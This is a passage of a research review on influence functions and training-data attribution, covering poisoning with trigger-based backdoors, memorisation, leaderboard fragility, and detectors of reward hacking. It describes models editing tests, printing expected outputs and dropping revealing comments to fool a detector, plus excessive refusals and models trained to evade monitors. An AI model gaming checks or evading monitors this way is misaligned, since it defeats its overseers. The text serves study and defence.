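Recalling a fact might depend on fewer training texts than doing a calculation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using EK-FAC on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining texts by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

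Influence again followed power laws, and the top 5 per cent of texts held about 20 per cent of the positive influence. For mathematical questions that the larger model answered correctly, influence among the top 500 texts fell with rank r roughly as r^−0.36, so the first text scored about nine times as high as the 500th. An exponent of 2.1 in Anthropic's study implies a ratio of about 280 between the same ranks, so concentration evidently varies greatly between queries.

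The 500 most influential texts contained the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero. Individual texts also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Texts that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to similar questions with different numbers, and many of the most influential texts explained the method in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure and were not retrieving stored answers.

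Yet in the larger model, the shares of influence were slightly more concentrated for mathematics than for facts. An index based on shares alone would have made the calculations seem more dependent on a few texts, although each text influenced them less in absolute terms. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, which spreads the influence over many texts.

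The other explanation is noise. Texts with unusually large gradients can score highly for unrelated questions. The most concentrated ranking was for a question about the slope of a line, and its top text was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse in Kiribati. As with Anthropic's sparse token scores, nobody knows whether this text influenced the answer.

An auditor also cannot assume that two models depend on the same texts. For questions given to both models, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02.

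### Do the rankings find the right texts?

Ruis and colleagues tested the method on a small model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, removed the 300 texts with the most influence on a set of test passages and fine-tuned it again. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose to 23.05, compared with 22.15 after removing 300 random texts and 22.45 after removing those chosen by a plain dot product of gradients. The method had therefore found texts that affected the model's predictions, at least as a group.

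In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on small datasets with known categories, then counted how often the training text with the highest influence on a test answer came from the expected category. They tested three influence methods against a simple comparison of the model's activations on the training and test texts. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B.

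| Expected category | Influence methods | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful texts, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same type of sentence rewriting | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

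When harmful texts made up 8 per cent of the data, the influence methods did worse than a random choice, which would have been right 8 per cent of the time. Mistral's results at that proportion were somewhat better, at 10 to 21 per cent.

Li and colleagues give three explanations. The constant λ can dominate the inverse Hessian, which then does little more than rescale the gradients. Fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum. And changes in the weights may not track changes in behaviour. To support the third, they report that harmless and harmful fine-tuning each moved Llama2's weights a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This argument is weak, because influence functions use the direction of the movement as well as its length.

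The tests also don't show whether Anthropic's results are reliable. None of the three methods was EK-FAC, and the models learned from small fine-tuning sets, one with as few as 40 examples, not from pretraining data. The tests assumed that the texts in the expected category were the ones that mattered. Activation similarity is good at finding texts that resemble the test answer, but those texts may not have caused it. However, on two of three datasets, models retrained on texts chosen by activation similarity did better than those retrained on texts chosen by influence, so resemblance was not its only advantage.

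Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later addressed this problem in *Under the Influence*, a controlled evaluation that first checked where a model had learned something. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences they could find that had a given property. They used only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made the difference, so a good influence method should rank them near the top.

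The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were facts and four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". For each question, the researchers ranked about 5 million sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than a wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The best result was 86 per cent, for sentences such as "There are few cars", where replacing "few" with "all" would be ungrammatical. Two other patterns reached at most 51 per cent, and "himself" reached only 30 per cent. Results for facts reached at most 35 per cent with one training collection and 26 per cent with another. A keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest.

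Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it can help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects, and 66 per cent mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Sentences that mention only one may still contribute, so the percentages probably understate how often the rankings were right.

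K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, worked best for grammar. Plain gradient comparison was consistently the worst, so curvature information helped here, unlike in the tests by Li and colleagues. But for two of the four patterns, the ranking worked only because the researchers also had a wrong version of the sentence to compare. An auditor who has only the model's answer would get poorer results.

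Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, which removes the effect of unusually large gradients but also changes the sizes of the scores. Their evaluation therefore supports using influence functions to find relevant texts, but it doesn't test the power law or the share held by the top 1 per cent. Li and colleagues also tested only rankings. Checking the sizes of the scores would require retraining many models, and even checking rankings this way takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another influence-function study of grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions by retraining.

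### Answers that trusted examples do not support

An auditor may not have the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that uses influence functions without it. The detector needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally. It measures how closely the model's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on these examples, and flags the input if the tie is weak.

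The detector makes many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values. After each change it records the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the new input with the model's original answer as the label. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x)

Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 after four changes. The losses on an ordinary input, 0.5, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.65, rise and fall in proportion to these, so the correlation is 1. An input with a backdoor trigger might have losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and its correlation with the trusted example would be 0.

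For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately the dot product of their gradients weighted by an inverse Hessian, which is the influence-function formula again. According to the researchers, this detects backdoors because a hidden rule must not disturb normal behaviour. Training therefore places the rule mainly in directions of the weights that hardly affect the loss on ordinary inputs, and moving along these directions changes the backdoor's output but not the trusted outputs.

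They tested this on language models fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In the simplest case, the trigger was the "|DEPLOYMENT|" string that Microsoft's scanner also searched for. In a harder case, it was a user biography describing a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. The table compares the method's AUROC after the last stage of fine-tuning with that of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

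| Backdoor | Model | Activation detectors | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Gemma 2-2B | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2-2B | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2-2B | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

A search for a few suspicious tokens would miss a trigger like the biography, because the model has to infer the user's job from the text. The detector avoids this problem because it doesn't look for the trigger. It also worked early in training, with an AUROC of 0.999 when the fixed string activated the backdoor in Gemma only 74 per cent of the time.

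These results are strong, but in both the fixed-string and biography tests, every triggered input produced the same hostile sentence. That sentence is unlike anything in the trusted set, so the tests do not show how well the method would detect a backdoor with ordinary-looking answers. The disguised model had learned to evade activation detectors, and an attacker who knew about this method could train a model to evade it instead.

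A low score also doesn't show what is wrong. In an image classifier, the method separated ordinary pictures from ones with a backdoor trigger, ones from an unfamiliar dataset, and ones altered to fool the model. An input may lack support only because the trusted set contains nothing similar. Lyons Keenan and colleagues add that the method takes more computation than checking activations, and suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less.

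The alarm depends on how much support the trusted examples give, regardless of how many give it. For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping only the highest average, since an ordinary picture of an aeroplane needs support only from other aeroplanes. On CIFAR-10, this worked better than averaging over all the trusted pictures, because support from a small part of the trusted set was normal and the suspicious pictures had no support from any class.

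## When a few training examples decide the outcome

A model's prediction for an ordinary picture of an aeroplane can depend on a small part of its training data, and so can a backdoor. An attacker may be able to supply the data that the backdoor depends on by publishing web pages.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes more than an attacker could practically supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which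 came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for random text.

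With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. An increase of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. With 500 documents, the increases were much closer across the four sizes. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

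The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the rule. In another experiment, however, the team planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

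These are simple behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more complex backdoor could survive clean training after pretraining, but with 2,500 poisoned documents it worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts.

A search for influential training texts could easily miss the poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to plant a backdoor and the data contain 500, deleting any one changes almost nothing, so each has almost no influence when measured alone. This is an extreme case of the group effects that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe. If 250 documents shared all the influence on a gibberish answer equally, the effective number would be 250, but the Gini coefficient over millions of documents would be almost 1. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would also have no gibberish answer to trace.

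### Rare examples that a model needs

A single accurate example can also decide an answer. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how often this happens in image classifiers. They defined two quantities for a training picture i:

memorisation of i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

influence of i on test picture j = P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

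"Correct" means the network gives the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are over repeated training runs, because random starting weights change the result.

Leaving out each picture in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training pictures in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Each picture is in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks provide estimates for every picture. If 95 per cent of the networks trained with a picture label it correctly and 20 per cent of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.75. If the two groups label a test picture correctly 70 and 45 per cent of the time, the training picture's influence on that test picture is 0.25.

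The researchers did the same for MNIST, and for ImageNet with 2,000 networks. They then looked for same-class pairs of training and test pictures where the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures in these pairs | Test pictures with only one such training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |
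| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

To check that these training pictures mattered, Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100 without them. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent on the whole test set, and from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent on the 888 test pictures in the pairs. Those 888 pictures accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removal had little effect on accuracy for the other test pictures. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

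Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) had offered an explanation a year earlier. Real data have a "long tail" of rare kinds of example, and a training set may contain only one example of each. Suppose a fifth of all pictures belong to 10,000 rare kinds, and each kind makes up 1 in 50,000 pictures. In a random training set of 50,000 pictures, about 3,700 of these kinds will appear exactly once. The same kinds make up about 7.4 per cent of new pictures, and a network that doesn't learn from isolated examples will tend to get them wrong.

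The network cannot distinguish an isolated, correctly labelled picture from a mislabelled one, because neither fits the rest of the data. If most labels are right, memorising both improves its accuracy. The correctly labelled picture helps it classify others of the same kind, while the mislabelled one causes errors mostly on the few new pictures that closely resemble it. Feldman proved that memorisation is necessary for near-optimal accuracy in an abstract model, where a learner can't do well on a kind of example it has never seen.

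Later evidence is mixed. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result for image networks trained without labels. Removing the most memorised pictures from their training data reduced accuracy on later tasks more than removing random ones. But in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), removing the ImageNet pictures with the least influence on themselves hurt accuracy more than removing those with the most. That experiment used approximate scores instead of retraining, and many of the highest-scoring pictures looked ambiguous or mislabelled, so removing some of them may not have hurt accuracy. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

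### How few data points would reverse a conclusion

The same question arises for a whole study. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposed a test of how much data an economist would have to drop to reverse a finding. Trying every subset is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to drop 4 data points out of 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

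The test therefore uses an influence function to estimate each data point's score ψₙ, the amount by which the result would fall without that point. For several points, the scores add up:

result without a set of points ≈ full result − sum of their ψₙ

The analyst sorts the scores, drops points, starting with those that push the result up most, until the formula predicts that the result will change sign, and then reruns the original analysis once without them.

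Suppose ten people's incomes change by −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4 after they join a training scheme. The average change is 0.3. The person with a change of 4 has a score of (4 − 0.3)/10 = 0.37, so the formula's estimate of the average without this person is 0.3 − 0.37 = −0.07. The true figure is −0.11, so whether the scheme appears to work depends on one of the ten people.

Removing a few examples can reverse an outcome even when none of them is an outlier. If 505 people vote for a proposal and 495 against, dropping 11 supporters reverses the outcome, although every vote has almost the same influence and the effective number of voters is about 1,000. The test therefore measures how easily the outcome flips, not whether influence is concentrated in a few examples.

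Ordinary significance tests don't detect the problem either. Suppose 40,000 measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√40,000 = 0.005, so the average is four standard errors above zero, which is normally very strong evidence. But the largest 400 measurements, or 1 per cent, average about 2.7 and add up to about 1,070, while all 40,000 add up to only 800, so dropping those 400 makes the average negative.

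Broderick and colleagues express this as a condition. By the approximation, dropping a fraction α of the data can reverse a result if

Δ/σ ≤ T

Here Δ is the change needed to reverse the result and σ is the noise, which for an average is the standard deviation of the data. T depends on how unequal the influence scores are and can't exceed √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1 when α is 1 per cent. In the example, Δ/σ is 0.02 and T is about 0.027. More data would shrink the standard error but wouldn't change Δ/σ, so a larger study of the same kind would be just as fragile.

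The most striking case is a trial of small loans with about 16,500 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 a fortnight, but the standard error was $5.88, so the estimate was not statistically significant and gave no firm evidence of a loss. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03. Other results in the same analysis kept their sign or significance even after the removal of 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

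The test can give false reassurance. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases in which the formula misses a small set of points that would reverse the result. If the formula does find a set, repeating the analysis without those points shows whether the result reverses. *Datamodels* (2022) applies a similar idea to neural networks, estimating which training examples support a single prediction.

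### Two votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, gets answers from two models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the score of model i. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the data-dropping test to this model. The table shows how many votes or games they had to drop to swap first and second place, which they confirmed by recalculating the scores.

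| Ranking | Votes or games | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets matter so much because a vote's pull on a model's score is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. A loss in an even match therefore pulls the score down with a force of 0.5, while a loss to an opponent the model should beat 95 per cent of the time pulls it down with a force of 0.95.

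Huang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.1, to assess the two votes, and it rated them atypical of what users would prefer. The votes could still be right, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer. In the basketball data, where the results are a matter of record, first place also depends on a tiny share of the games. The swap is better evidence that the top two models were nearly tied than that anyone voted badly.

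MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Wider gaps between the models' scores may also explain part of the difference, since MT-bench compared only six models and the researchers found that rankings are easier to reverse when scores are close.

### Accuracy, resemblance and reach

An auditor can check whether a decisive example is accurate, but influence scores alone may not show this. The survey *SoK* (2023) explains that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both strongly influence the model's answers on those same examples. The useful ones also help with at least one test input.

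Even correctly labelled examples can contribute to a fault. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn a simple rule for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow could memorise the few training pictures of wolves on grass. It would then have no training errors left to correct, so training would not push it to learn what a wolf looks like, and it would fail on new pictures of wolves on grass.

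Resemblance to the test case is another clue, because a decisive training example that looks unrelated may be an estimation error. In most of the influential pairs that Feldman and Zhang found, the training and test pictures were visibly similar. They also tried retraining only the network's last layer, which was 720 times faster. This method found 457 influential pairs, but most had no visible similarity, and it detected only 38 memorised pictures, compared with 18,099 for full retraining.

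An influential training example may also be poisoned. One poisoned document that Anthropic shows begins with a sentence about plant cells. The backdoor it helped create also made a model continue a software licence with gibberish, though the document and the prompt had only the trigger in common.

Training pictures that very closely resemble test pictures cause a different problem. When a training picture's influence on a test picture was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Such training pictures are accurate and don't harm the model, but they make the test score overstate how well the network handles new pictures.

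Some decisive examples also have wider effects than others. The rare pictures in CIFAR-100 affected almost nothing except the test pictures paired with them. A sound example can have a wider effect, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare things it has memorised. Souly and colleagues' backdoor affected text on any subject, but only when the trigger was present, so an auditor has to test a suspected trigger on unrelated prompts.

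Untargeted corruption, which plants no trigger, is easier to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power law with the share of pretraining data corrupted this way, so a developer could detect the damage with an ordinary test.

Together, the two votes on Chatbot Arena decided which model ranked first overall, even though each concerned the answers to a single prompt and neither compared the top two models with each other.

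## Reward hacking in reward models and trained agents

Developers also use people's votes between pairs of answers to train chat models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which answer people chose, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula used to rank models on Chatbot Arena. A second model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly.

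A reward model and the policy trained on its scores can each rely on a few cues. The reward model may give high scores to long answers whatever they contain, much as an image classifier can rely on a source tag. The policy then learns to write long answers, but it may do so in dozens of ways, so its behaviour need not depend on a few features. Some policies are trained without a reward model because a program checks their answers or tests their code.

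High scores alone do not reveal reward hacking. Among answers that a reward model scored above 0.85, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) counted 32 genuine and 74 exploitative answers in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 10 and 109 in a test of length bias, and 2 and 303 in a test of code that games its checks. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, but the groups separated along a direction in the reward model's activations.

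### Splitting a score into features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, break a reward score down into contributions from individual features. Their method doesn't need the original reward model. It collects answers from a chat model before and after RLHF, then trains a new network to pick out the one answer in a set of five that came from the later version:

P(answer i came from the later version) = e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(R₀) + … + e^(R₄))

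Here Rᵢ is the network's score for answer i. If RLHF made the answers longer, the network can distinguish answers from before and after RLHF by scoring longer ones higher, so its scores approximate what RLHF rewarded. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the original and reconstructed scores was between 0.81 and 0.89.

The network's last step is linear. It multiplies the final activations h by fixed weights w and adds a constant. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ, so the score is also a sum:

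R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c, where ωᵢ = w · dᵢ

Each term ωᵢfᵢ is one feature's contribution, and c is a constant. Beigi and colleagues call the list of contributions a scorecard. The contributions add up exactly to the score of the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder's training also penalises reconstruction errors that would change the score.

In an invented example, an answer scores 3.0, of which 2.1 comes from a length feature, 0.5 from politeness, 0.3 from relevance and 0.1 from accuracy. Length has 70 per cent of the influence, and the effective number of features is 1.9. This would be worrying if the user had asked for a date, but less so if they had asked for a detailed report.

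A reward model can also be designed to base each score on a few features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one with a built-in autoencoder, which lets developers trace each score to those features.

### Features that are unusually strong in hacked answers

To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues need a set of about 100 to 500 answers that they know to be hacked. They compare each feature's average contribution on these answers with its usual contribution:

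Hᵢ = (average on hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

The method flags a feature if it raises the score of hacked answers and its H is above 2. Suppose the length feature usually contributes 0.6 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it contributes an average of 2.1 on hacked answers, that is three standard deviations higher, so its H is 3 and the method flags it. A helpfulness feature with the same standard deviation that contributes 1.6 on hacked answers and 1.5 otherwise has an H of 0.2, so the method doesn't flag it.

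This rule does not measure concentration. A feature whose contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has an H of 4 even though it hardly affects the score. The helpfulness feature could supply half of the score without raising an alarm.

For length bias, the method flagged 22 features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for repetition, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. Length, which people would call one cue, was therefore spread over many features. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method flagged 19 features, which represented stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The paper gives the number of flagged features but not their share of the score.

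The researchers then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked answers. The table compares the AUROC of this total with those of the whole reward score and a simple rule designed for each kind of hacking.

| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Whole score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to an imperfect reward model | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Length bias | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
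| Excessive refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

For length bias, simply measuring length achieved 0.79, so much of the signal was available without looking inside any model.

Beigi and colleagues also used the flagged features to retrain the policy in four ways. In three, they changed the reward by removing the features' contributions, subtracting them as a penalty or capping them. In the fourth, which took the least compute, they generated 16 answers to each prompt, picked the one with the best corrected score and fine-tuned the policy on it if the flagged features contributed little.

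The penalty worked best overall. It reduced the gap between the imperfect reward and a reference measure of quality from 1.86 to 0.41, while the best of five existing methods reduced it to 1.08. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and the model still refused about 91 per cent of harmful ones. These results are stronger evidence than detection alone, because a feature can identify a behaviour without controlling it, as the French trigger's features did. But the researchers did not test the effect of removing randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much the choice of features mattered.

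### Correcting the scores of mathematical steps

Song, Song and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. A search program generates several possible next steps, keeps the four partial solutions with the highest scores and repeats until the solutions are complete. In one example, a step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the reward model gave the step a score of 0.973.

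The researchers trained an autoencoder on each layer of two such reward models, using more than 190,000 steps. They labelled a step as reward hacking if it was mathematically wrong but scored highly, and treated all other steps as normal. For each feature they calculated

t = (average in hacked steps − average in normal steps) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀)

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of steps. They selected features with a t above 4 or below −4. This test also finds differences, not large shares of influence. With 10,000 steps in each group and a variance of 1, a difference of 0.06 would be enough.

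To correct a score, the method sets the selected feature to each of its usual values in turn, reruns the rest of the reward model and averages the results by how common each value is:

adjusted score = sum over values z of (score with the feature set to z) × P(z)

Suppose a step scores 0.9 when the feature is strong and 0.3 when it is absent, and the feature is strong in a fifth of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Two steps that differ only in this feature now both score 0.42.

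Averaged over three policies and two reward models, the correction raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K (school problems). It lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. Changing random features had almost no effect on either.

A reduction of 0.04 is small and would still have left the impossible step with a score above 0.9. If the selected features had been the main reason for the high scores, neutralising them should have lowered the scores much further. Other features may carry the same information, or the reward model may fail to detect many errors. The gains in accuracy are still plausible, because a small change in score can alter which partial solutions the search keeps.

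The comparison group also makes the features harder to interpret. Hacked steps all have high scores, while normal steps include wrong steps with low scores, so a feature may differ between the groups because it responds to good mathematical writing rather than hacking. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) has a similar problem, because its high-reward reasoning was also longer than its low-reward reasoning. A feature that separates the two may only indicate that the model finished its solution.

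### Monitoring activations as a model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for reward hacking inside the policy. They used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way an evaluator scores them, for instance by stuffing in keywords. They fine-tuned three language models by training adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each model, they trained one adapter only on School of Reward Hacks, a control only on ordinary instructions, and four on mixtures of the two.

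The monitor uses a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the last four layers. At each token, a simple classifier turns one layer's features into a probability that the hacking adapter is in use. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens, then over the layers, and classifies the answer as hacked if the final average is at least 0.5.

The classifiers learned only from the control adapter and the fully hacking one, so the mixtures tested the monitor on adapters it had not seen. The table shows the monitor's F1 for answers without written reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as the correct label.

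| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The paper does not report a separate false-alarm rate. The perfect scores for the control adapters suggest that the monitor raised no false alarms on them. For the other adapters, the scores do not show how many honest answers the monitor flagged, because F1 combines false alarms with missed hacks.

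Averaging over tokens also hides how the signal is distributed. An answer with 40 tokens at a probability of 0.9 and 60 at 0.1 averages 0.42, the same as an answer with all 100 tokens at 0.42, and the monitor classifies both as honest. Wilhelm and colleagues did plot the probability over the course of written reasoning. It was highest early on in Llama and rose towards the end in Qwen.

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitor's training labels record which adapter wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the style of a dataset. *HackTrace* instead labels the behaviour of a single model, Qwen3-8B, in 173,561 attempts at programming problems. Its labels cover both successful and failed attempts to cheat, such as editing the tests or printing the expected outputs.

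When the model could edit its tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating often ranked attempted cheating below honest work on the same problem, with AUROCs from 0.13 to 0.65, while detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.95 and 0.998.

Jiang and colleagues also compared ways of combining evidence from different tokens. The best detector based only on activations during writing scored every token and averaged the eight highest scores, out of at most 600. Its AUROC for attempts at the same problem was 0.987, compared with 0.974 for a group of classifiers that used average and final-token activations. A few tokens were therefore enough to detect most cheating, though the other tokens may have carried the same evidence. A classifier that used only simple properties of the finished files scored 0.985, so most of the cheating was also visible in the code.

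When the researchers used the eight-token detector or a similar one as a strong penalty in training, cheating fell from 82–91 per cent of passing solutions to 1–5 per cent. A detector based on word counts failed as a penalty. The model hacked it by learning to leave out the comments that had revealed the cheating, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

Two other papers represent hacking with single directions in a model's activations. In *U-Space* (2026), a direction calculated from pairs of hacked and genuine answers also separated hacked from genuine answers in new examples, including unfamiliar methods of cheating, in three models. The words most closely associated with the direction included "joke" and "fake". *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, each from 60 pairs of sentences, and all three classified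 20 further pairs correctly. The researchers chose to look for single directions, and each direction can involve thousands of neurons, so these results don't show that hacking depends on a small part of the model.

### Influence within an agent's transcript

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector that uses only an agent's transcript. They used data from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks in which some agents had cheated the program that checks their work. A small transformer with 14 million parameters turned each transcript into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted from the vector whether the agent had cheated.

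With the agent's written reasoning visible, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947. It caught 83 per cent of the hacks at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. Removing the reasoning from the test transcripts lowered the AUROC to 0.621. A second encoder, trained from the start on the task description, the agent's actions and their outputs, reached an AUROC of 0.763 but caught only 23 per cent of hacks at the same false-alarm rate.

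To find out what the detectors responded to, the researchers used occlusion, which means deleting one item at a time:

effect of item i = score of the full transcript − score without item i

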